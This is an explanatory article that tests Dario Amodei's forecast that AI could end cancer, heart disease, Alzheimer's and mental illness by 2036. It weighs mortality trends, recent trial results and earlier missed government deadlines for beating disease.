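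These gains are smaller as a share of the whole process. For a drug that normally takes 12 years, cutting early research from four years to two and a half, as happened with rentosertib, reduces the total to ten and a half. Finishing the report on each of three trial phases ten weeks sooner saves at most another seven months. The drug then reaches patients in just under ten years, about 1.2 times as fast as before.

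In June 2026, The Decoder reports, Novartis head Narasimhan thought AI could cut drug development from 12 years to seven or eight and double the success rate from 8% to 16%. By November his hopes were more modest. Even a cut to seven years would make development only about 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic's scientists have been more cautious about trials than Amodei. When the company launched its life-science tools in October 2025, Kauderer-Abrams said AI could not shorten clinical trials and Claude would mainly help with data analysis and regulatory paperwork, according to Dataconomy. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that many obstacles to faster drug development had more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability. If that is right, a more intelligent model won't remove those obstacles without help from regulators, hospitals and drug companies.

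## Could cancer and heart disease end by 2036?

Cancer and heart disease will almost certainly not end by 2036, if "end" means anything close to Amodei's "relics of the past". Even after a very good decade, each would still kill millions of people a year, but for different reasons. Most cancers have no known cure once they have spread. Doctors know how to prevent most heart attacks, often with very cheap pills, but most people who need the pills don't get them or stop taking them. Discoveries made by AI would therefore help more with cancer, although medicine could probably reduce heart disease more by 2036.

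### Deaths and trends

Health agencies usually count heart disease together with strokes and other diseases of the blood vessels, so the table does too. The exceptions are the American case figure, which covers only first heart attacks, and the American mortality trend, which covers only heart disease.

| | Cancer | Heart and circulatory disease |
|---|---|---|
| World cases | 20.6 million new cases in 2024 | 626 million people living with it in 2023 |
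| World deaths | 9.8 million in 2024 | 19.2 million in 2023 |
| US cases | 2.1 million new cases expected in 2026 | About 605,000 first heart attacks a year |
| US deaths | 626,000 expected in 2026 | 916,000 in 2023 |
| World age-standardised mortality | Down 24% in 1990–2023, or 0.8% a year | Down 15% in 2010–2021, or 1.4% a year |
| US age-standardised mortality | Down 34% in 1991–2023, lately by 1.5% a year | Heart disease alone down 27% in 2004–2023, or 1.6% a year |

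The world cancer counts come from *Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026), the world trend from *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* (2025), and the American figures from the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026). The world heart disease counts come from *The European Program for Prevention (EPP)*, and most of the other heart disease figures come from the American Heart Association's *2026 Heart Disease and Stroke Statistics Update Fact Sheet* (2026).

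Progress against heart disease in the United States has slowed. The death rate fell from 221.6 per 100,000 people in 2004 to 162.1 in 2023, according to the American Heart Association's *2026 Heart Disease and Stroke Statistics Update* (2026). But most of that fall came before 2012, and the rate in 2023 was about the same as in 2019.

The American cancer trend is also better than most. Among eight rich countries, the cancer death rate fell by 29% in the United States between 2000 and 2020 but by only 17% in Japan, according to *Evolution of birth-cohort patterns in lifestyle-associated cancer mortality across high-income countries*. In his 2024 essay, Amodei relied on a decline of about 2% a year. At the recent American pace of 1.5% a year, the cancer death rate would fall by 78% in a century, and at the world's pace of 0.8%, it would fall by just over half.

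Researchers who extend these trends reach different forecasts. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* forecasts that the world's age-standardised cancer death rate will fall by only 5.6% between 2024 and 2050. *Global, regional, and national burden of 34 cancer groups across 204 countries*, which uses an earlier round of data from the same project, forecasts a fall of 29.6% between 2021 and 2050. Neither forecast accounts for powerful AI, so they don't refute Amodei, but they give an idea of what AI would have to improve on.

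### Why cancer comes back

Cancer starts when a cell picks up mutations that make it keep dividing. The mutations differ even between cells in one tumour, which is the main reason drugs stop working.

A tumour the size of a grape has roughly a billion cells. Suppose one cell in ten million has a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug kills almost all the cells and the tumour vanishes from the scan, but about 100 cells survive. They keep dividing, and a few months or years later the patient has a tumour that the drug no longer works against.

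Doctors can counter drug resistance by giving two drugs at once. If one cell in ten million resists each drug, and the causes are unrelated, only one in 100 trillion resists both, so a tumour of a billion cells probably contains none. Doctors learned to cure most childhood leukaemia with combinations like this. But side effects add up, and sometimes a single change protects a cell from both drugs, for example by helping it pump them out.

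Cancer is harder to treat once it has spread. A surgeon can often remove a single tumour, but not hundreds of tiny ones scattered through the liver, bones and brain. Norwegian death records suggest that spread causes about two-thirds of deaths from solid tumours, which is lower than the often-quoted figure of 90% for all cancer deaths. The table gives the American Cancer Society's five-year survival rates, which compare patients with other people of the same age.

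| Cancer | Survival if it is still in one organ | Survival if it has spread to distant parts of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Breast (women) | Over 99% | 33% |
| Prostate | Over 99% | 38% |
| Melanoma, a skin cancer | Over 99% | 35% |
| Bowel | 91% | 15% |
| Lung | 65% | 10% |
| Pancreas | 44% | 3% |
| Liver | 38% | 3% |

People who survive five years are not always cured. Breast cancer survival, for instance, falls from 92% after five years to 86% after ten. The figures in the first column also slightly overstate medicine's success, because screening finds some slow cancers that would never have killed anyone.

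Doctors now cure most patients with testicular cancer and Hodgkin lymphoma, including some whose cancer has spread, and 92% of children with the most common childhood leukaemia survive five years. But the five-year survival rate is only 13% for people with pancreatic cancer and below 10% for children with diffuse intrinsic pontine glioma, a brain tumour.

Five-year survival for cancers that have spread rose from 17% in the mid-1990s to 35%, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). For myeloma, a blood cancer, overall survival rose from 32% to 62%. But much of this progress comes from controlling cancer rather than curing it. Rebecca Siegel, who led the report, described the progress as "turning many cancers from a death sentence into a chronic disease".

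The best precedent for Amodei's prediction is imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia. Patients first took it in a trial in June 1998, and American regulators approved it in May 2001. People with this leukaemia used to die within a few years, and many now live about as long as anyone else. So a drug that works extremely well can go from its first trial to approval in three years and almost stop a cancer from killing people. But this leukaemia nearly always depends on one genetic fault, which is unusual for a cancer, and most patients keep taking the drug for life.

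### The strongest new cancer treatments

In October 2026, the drug companies Merck and Moderna published the full results of a Phase 3 trial of a **personalised mRNA vaccine**. After surgeons remove a patient's melanoma, the companies read its DNA and make a vaccine that teaches the immune system to recognise up to 34 of the tumour's mutations. All 1,137 patients in the trial received pembrolizumab, a standard immune drug.

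Steinzor (2026) reports in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* that after two years, 82% of patients who got the vaccine were alive with no sign of cancer, compared with 70% of those who didn't. The vaccine therefore prevented a relapse or death in about one in eight patients who got it. The ASCO Post's *INTerpath-001 Trial of mRNA-Based Individualized Neoantigen Therapy* reports that patients in an earlier, smaller trial were still benefiting after five years.

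This is a real advance, and the companies are testing the vaccine in other cancers, including lung cancer. But nearly a fifth of the vaccinated patients relapsed or died within two years, and it is too early to know whether the vaccine helps people live longer. Conditions also favoured the vaccine, because melanoma has many mutations for the immune system to attack and surgeons had already removed every tumour they could see. Moderna's shares fell 21% after the results because investors had hoped for more.

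**KRAS** is a gene that switches cell growth on and off, and in about nine in ten pancreatic cancers a mutation keeps it on. Chemists spent almost 40 years looking for a drug that would block it, and the first was approved in 2021. In a trial of 345 people with lung cancer, that drug, sotorasib, typically held the disease back for 5.6 months, compared with 4.5 on chemotherapy, but patients lived no longer. A newer drug, daraxonrasib, blocks many forms of KRAS. In trials, people whose pancreatic cancer had resisted an earlier treatment typically lived for a little over a year on it, about twice as long as patients like them usually live on chemotherapy. That is a remarkable improvement for pancreatic cancer, but it is far from a cure.

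**Engineered immune cells**, the CAR-T therapy that Amodei listed among biology's great discoveries, may already be curing some people. In a study reported in 2025 of 97 people whose myeloma had come back after several treatments, a third were alive and free of progression five years after a single infusion, without further treatment. Results in solid tumours are much weaker. In a Chinese trial of 156 people with advanced cancer in or near the stomach, also published in 2025, patients who got the cells typically lived 7.9 months, compared with 5.5 for the rest. The engineered cells have trouble getting into solid tumours, and some of the cancer cells lack the marker that the therapy targets.

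**Blood tests for early detection** could help more people than any of these drugs, because patients do much better when their cancer is found before it spreads. The American company Grail sells a test that looks for fragments of tumour DNA. In a study of more than 23,000 people, about 62% of those with a positive result had cancer, which is good for a screening test. But the test picked up only about 40% of the cancers that doctors found within a year. In February 2026, Grail announced that a British trial of the test in 142,000 people had missed its main goal, a clear fall in cancers found at the two most advanced stages.

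### What AI could add against cancer

AI's best-tested contribution so far is in screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, using AI to help radiologists read mammograms found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by pairs of radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Slightly fewer cancers were diagnosed between screenings, which suggests that at least some of the extra cancers found were medically important.

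More capable AI could help most with resistance to treatment. It might predict how a particular tumour will evade a drug and choose a second drug in advance. It could also pick better mutations for each patient's vaccine to target, or design immune cells that recognise several markers at once. These problems involve huge numbers of possible combinations, which suits Amodei's picture of many AI copies working in parallel. But testing a combination still requires patients and years of follow-up.

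If the annual decline in the American cancer death rate doubled at once to 3%, the rate would be 26% lower after ten years. At 4% a year, it would be about a third lower. The rate is unlikely to fall much further than that by 2036, because a drug has to be in wide use for several years before it makes a large difference to national deaths. In this best case, a few more cancers would probably become curable for most patients, and many more people would live for years with cancer that has spread.

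The number of new cases would hardly change. None of these treatments prevents a first cancer, and many of the tumours that doctors will find in 2036 are already growing. The exceptions are cancers that people can prevent by other means, such as vaccination against HPV, which causes most cervical cancer.

### The cancers that medicine could already prevent or cure

Sung and colleagues cite an estimate that 48% of the world's cancer deaths are potentially avoidable with existing knowledge. Prevention, such as less smoking, accounts for 33%, and earlier detection and better access to treatment account for the other 15%. Cancer kills 9.8 million people a year, so that 15% is about 1.5 million deaths. Avoiding the remaining 52%, about five million deaths, would require new knowledge.

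*WHO calls for urgent action* (2026), a joint statement by the World Health Organization and its cancer agency, IARC, reports that 87% of women with breast cancer in high-income countries survive for five years, compared with about 42% in low-income countries. It also reports that availability of the 20 highest-priority cancer medicines ranges from 9% to 54% in poorer countries and from 68% to 94% in rich ones.

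Governments agreed in 2015 that by 2030 they would cut early deaths from diseases such as cancer by a third. Only 12 countries are on track to do so for cancer, according to the McCabe Centre's *WHO releases 2026 Global Status Report on Cancer* (2026). An AI-designed cure would reach patients through the same hospitals and budgets. Personalised vaccines and CAR-T cells would be especially hard to deliver, because a factory has to make each dose for one person.

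### How arteries narrow

Most heart attacks are the end of a process that began decades earlier. Particles carrying LDL cholesterol, the "bad" kind, slip into the wall of an artery and get stuck. Immune cells swallow them and die, leaving a fatty lump called a plaque, and scar tissue grows over it. The plaque may slowly narrow the artery, but the greater danger is that the scar tissue tears and a blood clot forms over the tear, blocking the artery within minutes. The heart muscle supplied by that artery then starts to die.

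This process starts early in life. American army doctors examined the hearts of 300 soldiers killed in the Korean War, whose average age was 22, and found visible disease in the arteries of 77%. Most people who will have a heart attack in 2036 therefore already have plaques.

Drugs can stop plaques from growing and make them less likely to tear, but they remove very little of the plaque. In one trial, people took a statin, the standard cholesterol pill, with a powerful injected drug. After 18 months, the share of the artery taken up by plaque had fallen by about one percentage point. Dead heart muscle doesn't grow back. About 7.7 million American adults have heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, often after a heart attack. Curing them would require repairing the heart in a way that nobody yet can.

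### The pills people don't take

Prevention is much further along. High blood pressure, LDL cholesterol, poor diet, air pollution and other risks that people can change account for 79.6% of the world's heart and circulatory disease, according to *The European Program for Prevention (EPP)*. That is an upper limit on what prevention could achieve, since no country will get rid of every risk. But the basic drugs listed in WHO's *Cardiovascular diseases (CVDs)* (2025) are all old and cheap: aspirin, statins and four kinds of blood-pressure pill.

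About 1.4 billion people had high blood pressure in 2024, and just over one in five had it under control, according to WHO's *Uncontrolled high blood pressure puts over a billion people at risk* (2025). Only 28% of low-income countries reported that all the recommended medicines were generally available. In a statement on the same report, WHO (2025) estimated that getting effective treatment to half of the people affected could prevent 76 million deaths by 2050. That would be about three million a year, using treatments that already exist.

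Poverty is only part of the explanation. In the United States, only 23% of adults with diabetes have their blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol all at recommended levels, according to the American Heart Association (2026). High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so people don't know they have it, or they feel fine and stop taking the pills. Doctors also often leave patients on a dose that is too low.

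A trial of about 34,000 people in 326 villages in rural China shows how much better the same pills can work. Researchers trained village doctors, who have much less schooling than ordinary physicians, to follow simple steps for prescribing and adjusting cheap drugs. After 18 months, 57% of patients in the villages with trained doctors had blood pressure below 130/80, compared with 20% in the other villages. Over three years, patients in the villages with trained doctors had a third fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events than those in the other villages.

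This is where AI could save the most lives from heart disease by 2036. Software could do for a nurse or pharmacist what the trained doctors did in those villages, by working out doses, spotting people at risk and reminding patients to take their pills. That would take far less capable AI than a "country of geniuses". But somebody still has to pay for the drugs and get them to the village, and patients have to take them for life.

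### New drugs for the heart

The most ambitious new treatment is meant to end the need for daily pills. PCSK9 is a protein that stops the liver from clearing LDL out of the blood. Some people are born with a broken copy of its gene. In a study of Black Americans, people with a broken copy had 28% less LDL and 88% less coronary heart disease than people without one. Having lower cholesterol from birth seems to protect people far better than starting to lower it at 60.

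**Gene editing** could give adults the same change with one infusion. In 2025, Verve Therapeutics reported switching off the PCSK9 gene in the livers of 14 people. At the highest dose, LDL fell by 53% on average. Later that year, CRISPR Therapeutics reported a fall of about 49% at the highest dose in a 15-person trial targeting a different gene. Both were small, early safety trials that could not show whether the treatments prevent heart attacks.

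The people most likely to receive gene editing by 2036 are the roughly one in 300 who inherit very high cholesterol. Giving a permanent treatment to millions of healthy people would require much stronger proof of safety, and American regulators recommend following gene-edited patients for up to 15 years. AI could help design more accurate editing tools, but it can't currently predict how an edit will affect a patient after 15 years.

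**Lipoprotein(a)** is another particle that carries cholesterol. About one person in five has a high level, which is mostly inherited, and diet and statins do almost nothing to lower it. In a 2025 trial of 320 people, the highest dose of the drug lepodisiran cut the level by about 94% for months at a time. Lowering it may or may not prevent heart attacks. Novartis began testing this in 2019 with a similar drug in more than 8,000 people. The trial was still running six years later because researchers had to wait for enough participants to fall ill.

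**Weight-loss drugs** already have that proof. One trial followed 17,604 overweight people who had heart or artery disease but not diabetes for about three years. In that time, 6.5% of those on semaglutide had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease, compared with 8.0% of those on a placebo. That is a fifth fewer, but doctors had to treat about 67 people to prevent one such case. A 2025 trial of about 13,000 people with diabetes found 8% fewer such events on the stronger drug tirzepatide than on an older drug of the same type, but the difference was too small to prove that tirzepatide was better.

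These drugs matter because obesity is reducing the other gains. About 40% of American adults are obese, and the number of deaths worldwide linked to high body weight rose by 43% between 2010 and 2021. Patents on semaglutide ran out in China and India in 2026, so many more people should be able to afford it. Most people regain weight when they stop taking these drugs, so this treatment too controls a disease without curing it.

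Heart disease could still fall quickly, because pills that lower blood pressure and cholesterol start preventing heart attacks within a year or two. Between 2000 and 2010, the American death rate from heart disease fell by about 3.5% a year. Returning to that pace would make it 30% lower by 2036. A fall of 5% a year, or 40% over the decade, is about the most that seems plausible, and nearly everyone who needs the old drugs would have to take them, along with some of the new ones. If the death rate fell by 40% worldwide, heart and circulatory disease would still kill more than 11 million people a year, before counting the effect of an ageing population.

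## Could Alzheimer's disease and mental illness end by 2036?

Neither will end by 2036. By then doctors might delay Alzheimer's in many people, but they are very unlikely to be able to restore what existing patients have lost. Mental illness covers so many conditions that doctors could learn to cure some while hundreds of millions of people still had others. Amodei has a better case for mental illness in one way, because people often recover from depression, sometimes within days, though making the recovery last is harder.

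### How Alzheimer's develops

About 57 million people had dementia in 2021, according to WHO, and nearly 10 million more develop it each year. Alzheimer's accounts for 60–70% of cases. In the United States, about 7.2 million people aged 65 or over had Alzheimer's in 2025. A widely used forecast is that 153 million people worldwide will have dementia by 2050. If the number grows at a steady rate, it will be about 95 million in 2036. The risk at any given age has been falling in Europe and North America, by about 13% a decade, but the number of old people is growing faster.

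Two proteins build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. **Amyloid** is a fragment that enzymes cut from a larger protein on the surface of nerve cells. These fragments clump together into plaques between the cells. **Tau** normally steadies the tiny tubes along which a nerve cell moves its supplies. In Alzheimer's, it comes loose from the tubes and forms tangles inside the cells, which eventually die.

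Amyloid starts to build up about 20 years before symptoms appear. Tau spreads later and matches memory loss much more closely. Someone who first becomes forgetful in 2036 has therefore probably had amyloid building up since about 2016. That makes a ten-year deadline hard to meet, because most of the people who will fall ill by then have already begun to develop the disease.

### Does amyloid cause the disease?

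According to the leading theory, amyloid starts Alzheimer's and sets off the spread of tau, which does most of the damage. The best evidence is genetic. Some families carry mutations that change how the body makes amyloid, and carriers almost always develop Alzheimer's, often in their forties or fifties. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid is cut from, and most of them develop the disease too. A rare mutation found in Iceland reduces amyloid and protects carriers from the disease.

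But many older people have plaques and think normally, and for two decades companies tested anti-amyloid drugs that did not help patients. Two antibodies that clear plaques, lecanemab and donanemab, finally slowed the disease in large trials. Researchers scored patients on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, where higher scores are worse.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,795 | 1,736 |
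| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average decline on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Average decline on the placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points, or 27% | 0.70 points, or 29% |
| Patients with brain swelling | 12.6% | 24.0% |

*Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* reports the lecanemab scores. Medicom, a publisher of conference reports, adds that if the trend in the trial continued, treated patients would take 25.5 months to decline as much as the placebo group did in 18, a delay of seven and a half months. Patients on both drugs still got worse. For a patient with mild impairment, doctors usually consider a change meaningful only if it is at least one point, so many families would not notice the average benefit.

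The brain swelling usually causes no symptoms, but it can kill. In the donanemab trial, 52 patients had swelling with symptoms, and researchers attributed three deaths to the treatment. The risk is highest for people with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4, who are also especially likely to get Alzheimer's. Honig, Sabbagh and colleagues report in *Updated safety results from phase 3 lecanemab study in early Alzheimer's disease* that 34.5% of people with two copies had swelling on lecanemab.

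In April 2026, reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, pooled 17 trials of anti-amyloid antibodies with 20,342 patients. They judged the effect on memory and thinking "trivial" and advised researchers to try other approaches, according to Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*. Many Alzheimer's researchers objected. Only two of the 17 trials tested drugs now in use, and Bart De Strooper of University College London said the reviewers had turned progress into "statistical noise", Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports. His colleague Robert Howard replied that even in the individual trials, the benefit was only about 2% of the range of the scales used to measure it.

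De Strooper is right that including failed drugs lowers the average. But excluding them only returns us to the modest figures in the table.

Supporters of the theory also point to a later analysis of the donanemab trial, in which patients who ended with less amyloid declined more slowly (epocrates, *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer's progression*, 2025). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those patients may have started with less amyloid and milder disease.

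Lecanemab's benefit may grow with time. Five years after the trial began, treated patients were 2.05 points better off than similar people in an outside study, according to EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026). But the placebo comparison ended after 18 months, and people who stay on a drug for five years may differ from those in the outside study.

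A plausible explanation for all this is that amyloid starts the disease but tau keeps it going, so clearing amyloid after symptoms begin comes too late to help much. If so, existing drugs might do far more for people who have plaques but no symptoms. If amyloid is not the cause, researchers will first have to find another target.

### Other drugs

In November 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that its weight-loss drug semaglutide had slowed Alzheimer's no more than a placebo over two years, in two trials with a total of 3,808 patients. The company had tried it partly because people with diabetes who took such drugs seemed to get dementia less often.

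**AR1001**, a pill meant to increase blood flow to the brain, also showed no clear benefit in a trial of 1,535 patients. pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports that the pill did better in patients who took no other dementia drug, but a result seen in only some of a trial's patients often disappears when researchers repeat the test.

The most interesting result of 2026 came from **diranersen**, a drug that makes the brain produce less tau. In a Phase 2 trial, patients on the lowest dose declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those who had started on a placebo. The difference, 1.09 points, is larger than the effect of either antibody in the table. But the trial had missed its main goal, and *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that by 96 weeks all the patients knew they were due to receive the real drug. Higher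 doses also worked less well, which is odd if the benefit comes from lowering tau.

The Phase 3 trial of diranersen should start in 2027. Donanemab took about four years to get from the start of its main trial to American approval, so if diranersen works, it could be on sale around 2031, within Amodei's deadline. But it would only slow Alzheimer's, as donanemab does.

### Treating people before symptoms

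The first large prevention trial failed. Researchers gave 1,169 people with amyloid but no symptoms either a placebo or solanezumab, an older antibody. After four and a half years, the drug had made no difference, but it does not clear existing plaques.

A small 2025 study of families with Alzheimer's mutations was more encouraging. Twenty-two people who had taken a plaque-clearing antibody for an average of eight years seemed to have about half the usual risk of developing symptoms. That would be a large benefit if real, but the estimate is uncertain because so few people took part and there was no placebo group for most of that time.

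A much better test of the amyloid theory is under way. Eli Lilly is giving donanemab or a placebo to people aged 55 to 80 with no symptoms, in a study that lasts up to 332 weeks (more than six years). ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)* lists almost 3,000 participants. Lilly expects to finish in November 2027.

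Doctors can now look for Alzheimer's with a blood test for p-tau217, a form of tau. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) describes one such test, which detects signs of amyloid in people who already have memory problems. A reliable blood test would make it much cheaper to find healthy people at risk. It might also give researchers the surrogate endpoint they need, but only if they first show that people whose results improve stay well.

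### Alzheimer's in 2036

If Lilly's trial succeeds, regulators could approve preventive treatment in about 2029. Dementia becomes roughly twice as common with every five years of age, so a drug that delayed it by five years would eventually halve the number of new cases. But an estimated 315 million people have amyloid without symptoms, and current antibodies require infusions and repeated brain scans. If a rich country treated half the people at risk with a drug that halved their risk, its new cases would fall by a quarter, which is about the most that seems plausible by 2036.

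Preventing new cases would not help people who already have the disease. 57 million people have dementia and 10 million more develop it each year, which implies that people live with it for about six years on average. Even if nobody developed it after November 2032, roughly half of the people who had it then would still be living with it in November 2036.

For Alzheimer's to be a relic of the past by 2036, patients who have already lost abilities would need to regain them. Doctors would have to replace dead nerve cells and get the new ones to connect correctly. Even then, old memories might be gone, since the brain stores them in connections that the disease has destroyed. Even to prevent the disease reliably, researchers still need to find out how amyloid sets off tau and why some people with plaques stay well.

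### Why mental illness is so many problems

More than a billion people, about one in seven, were living with a mental disorder in 2021, according to figures WHO published in September 2025. Of these, 359 million had an anxiety disorder, 332 million had depression, 37 million had bipolar disorder and 23 million had schizophrenia. About 727,000 people died by suicide that year.

Doctors define most of these conditions by their symptoms. To diagnose depression, an American psychiatrist looks for at least five of nine symptoms over two weeks, one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. That allows 227 combinations, and two people with the diagnosis may share only one symptom.

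The causes of mental illness are just as varied. Geneticists have linked 287 regions of the genome to schizophrenia, nearly all with tiny effects. Yet when one identical twin has schizophrenia, the other has it less than half the time, so factors other than genes must also contribute. Problems before birth, childhood abuse, poverty and bereavement raise the risk of mental illness. About half of the people who develop a mental disorder do so before age 18.

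Researchers sometimes discover that some people with a psychiatric diagnosis have a distinct, curable disease. In 2007, they described an illness in which the immune system attacks a receptor on nerve cells. Patients often have delusions and hallucinations, and doctors had misdiagnosed some of them with schizophrenia. A laboratory test can now detect the illness, and about 80% of patients recover well with treatment that calms the immune system. AI could look for more such diseases in genetic data, scans and blood samples. This may be its best chance of producing cures in psychiatry, but nobody knows how many such diseases remain to be found.

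### How well treatments work

In trials of antidepressants, about half of patients on the drug respond, meaning their symptoms fall by at least half, compared with more than a third of patients on a placebo. Patients who respond can still have symptoms. In a large American study, only about a third of patients became nearly free of symptoms on their first drug.

Many who recover become ill again. In an English trial of 478 long-term antidepressant users who felt well enough to stop, 39% of those who stayed on the drugs relapsed within a year, compared with 56% of those who switched to a placebo. Antipsychotics reduce relapse in schizophrenia by more, from about 60% within a year on a placebo to about a quarter on the drugs. But only about one person in seven with schizophrenia makes a full recovery that lasts for years.

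The most common antidepressants block nerve cells from reabsorbing the chemical serotonin, but neuroscientists cannot clearly explain why this relieves depression, according to a Stanford review of emerging technology (2026).

The table shows results for some of the newest treatments.

| Treatment | Condition | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xanomeline-trospium, a pill | Schizophrenia | 252 | After five weeks, symptoms fell by 21 points on a scale from 30 to 210, and by 12 on a placebo |
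| Psilocybin, one dose | Depression that had resisted treatment | 258 | After six weeks, 3.6 points better than a placebo on a 60-point scale |
| MDMA with therapy | Post-traumatic stress disorder | 104 | 71% no longer had the disorder, compared with 48% on a placebo with therapy |
| Intensive magnetic stimulation for five days | Depression that had resisted treatment | 29 | 79% were nearly free of symptoms at some point in the next four weeks, compared with 13% on a sham treatment |
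| Implanted stimulator for a nerve in the neck | Depression that had resisted treatment | 493 | After a year, no better on the main measure than an implant that was switched off |

Xanomeline-trospium, which American regulators approved in 2024, was the first schizophrenia drug in decades to work in a new way. But in 2025 it failed to show a clear benefit when researchers added it to patients' existing drugs. Psychedelics are hard to test because people can usually tell whether they got the drug. That was one reason American regulators rejected MDMA in 2024 and asked for another trial.

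The magnetic stimulation result is impressive, but it comes from only 29 people and needs confirmation. Doctors scan each patient's brain to choose where to aim the pulses, then give ten short sessions a day. Kallioniemi, who works on brain stimulation, hopes the next devices will read brain activity and adjust to it during treatment. In *Minds that can meet the future*, Kallioniemi writes that this could make treatment-resistant illness rare, but acknowledges that the science is incomplete.

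### Amodei's argument about the brain

Amodei guessed in 2024 that illnesses such as depression and schizophrenia are a mix of "something went wrong biochemically" and "something went wrong with the neural network, at a high level". If he is right, the brain cells are mostly still there, and doctors need to change how those cells work together. That would make depression a much easier problem than Alzheimer's, which kills brain cells.

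Good evidence supports this view of depression. The anaesthetic ketamine can lift depression within hours, and electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors trigger a brief seizure under anaesthetic, often ends a severe episode within weeks. No treatment could rebuild a damaged brain that fast, so the patient's brain must still have been able to work normally. But about half of the people who recover with electroconvulsive therapy relapse within a year, even with further treatment, perhaps because whatever caused the episode is still there. The evidence is weaker for schizophrenia, which seems to begin with changes in how the brain develops, years before the first symptoms.

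Amodei is counting on tools that measure and adjust single nerve cells, but these work best in animals. Optogenetics, for example, usually requires researchers to add a gene to the cells and put a light source inside the brain. Implants can record from single cells in people, which has helped paralysed patients move a cursor. But Paradromics, which makes such implants and would benefit if they helped with mood too, says it is still unknown whether recording in that much detail helps with psychiatric symptoms.

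Amodei also argues that AI research itself helps explain the brain. Engineers can switch off one part of an artificial neural network and run it again thousands of times, which nobody can do to a person. He thinks neuroscientists should focus more on the brain's goals and how it learns, and less on the details of its computations. He believes engineers have shown that a simple goal and a lot of data can produce very complex behaviour.

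AI research has helped scientists understand the brain before. In the 1990s, they noticed that cells releasing the chemical dopamine behave much like a signal in an AI learning algorithm. The cells fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. This changed how scientists think about addiction, since many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly and so may teach the brain to keep wanting them. But almost 30 years later, the discovery has not led to a cure for addiction.

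Engineers can inspect every number in an AI model and still often can't explain what it does. Amodei wrote in 2025 that people do not understand how their own AI creations work. A living brain is far harder to inspect, so psychiatrists will probably get better theories from AI research well before they get cures.

In the 2024 essay, he also suggested screening embryos to prevent mental illness. That can't help by 2036, because schizophrenia usually appears in the late teens or twenties, and a child born in 2028 would be only eight.

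### Mental illness in 2036

AI could make the quickest difference by providing therapy, through what Amodei's essay calls an "AI coach". In a 2025 trial of 210 adults, people with depression who used an AI chatbot called Therabot reported that their symptoms fell by half on average after eight weeks. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so part of the difference between the groups may be due to attention and hope. Still, a chatbot doesn't have to be manufactured and can reach people who have no therapist. According to WHO, fewer than 10% of people with mental disorders in low-income countries get care.

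Simple therapy from people with little training can work very well. In Zimbabwe, researchers taught health workers with no background in psychiatry, many of them grandmothers, to sit with people on a bench outside the clinic and help them solve their problems. After six months, 14% of their clients still had a common mental disorder, compared with 50% of people who got improved ordinary care. Good AI software might make similar help widely available before 2036, although people may not respond to software as they do to a person.

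If the new treatments hold up and AI therapy spreads, perhaps half to two-thirds of people treated for depression could be nearly free of symptoms by 2036, and fewer would relapse. Doctors might also have tests and cures for a few small groups of patients now diagnosed with disorders such as schizophrenia. To go much further, researchers would first have to find out which diseases each diagnosis covers and how to make recovery permanent.

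Even that much progress might not greatly reduce the number of people who are ill. Many more people in rich countries get treatment for depression and anxiety than in 1990, but surveys have not found that these conditions have become less common.

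## How have similar promises turned out?

Since 1970, American officials have set three well-known deadlines for beating cancer or Alzheimer's that have now passed, and they missed all three. The research still saved many lives, but over decades rather than years. Amodei has a better record on AI, where he has usually been right about the direction of change but has sometimes expected it too soon.

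| Goal | Set in | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer | 1970 | 1976 | Missed, and deaths rose |
| End suffering and death from cancer in the US | 2003 | 2015 | Missed, with about 596,000 deaths that year |
| Prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's | 2012 | 2025 | Missed, but two drugs slow it |
| Cure, prevent or manage all diseases | 2016 | 2100 | Not due |
| Halve the US cancer death rate | 2022 | 2047 | Not due, and progress is too slow so far |

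### The war on cancer

In September 1970, Congress called for a national crusade to conquer cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. The resolution passed unanimously, according to *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie, 1971), a briefing for members of Congress. A panel of 26 advisers then proposed making the conquest of cancer a national goal, much as the moon landing had been. In January 1971, President Richard Nixon asked for an extra $100 million to look for a cure.

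*The National Cancer Act of 1971*, which Nixon signed that December, was more cautious. Congress set no date and wrote only that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time" when better prevention and treatment arrived. It authorised 15 new cancer centres and $1.5 billion for research over three years. At the signing, Nixon still spoke of "the conquest of cancer", according to the National Cancer Institute. In 2026, Amodei's speech was likewise bolder than the cautious document from Anthropic's founders.

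About 377,000 Americans died of cancer in 1976, up from an estimated 335,000 in 1971. The population was growing and ageing, but even the age-standardised death rate did not peak until 1991. Smoking was a major reason. McKenzie noted that men's death rate from lung cancer had risen more than fifteenfold in 40 years.

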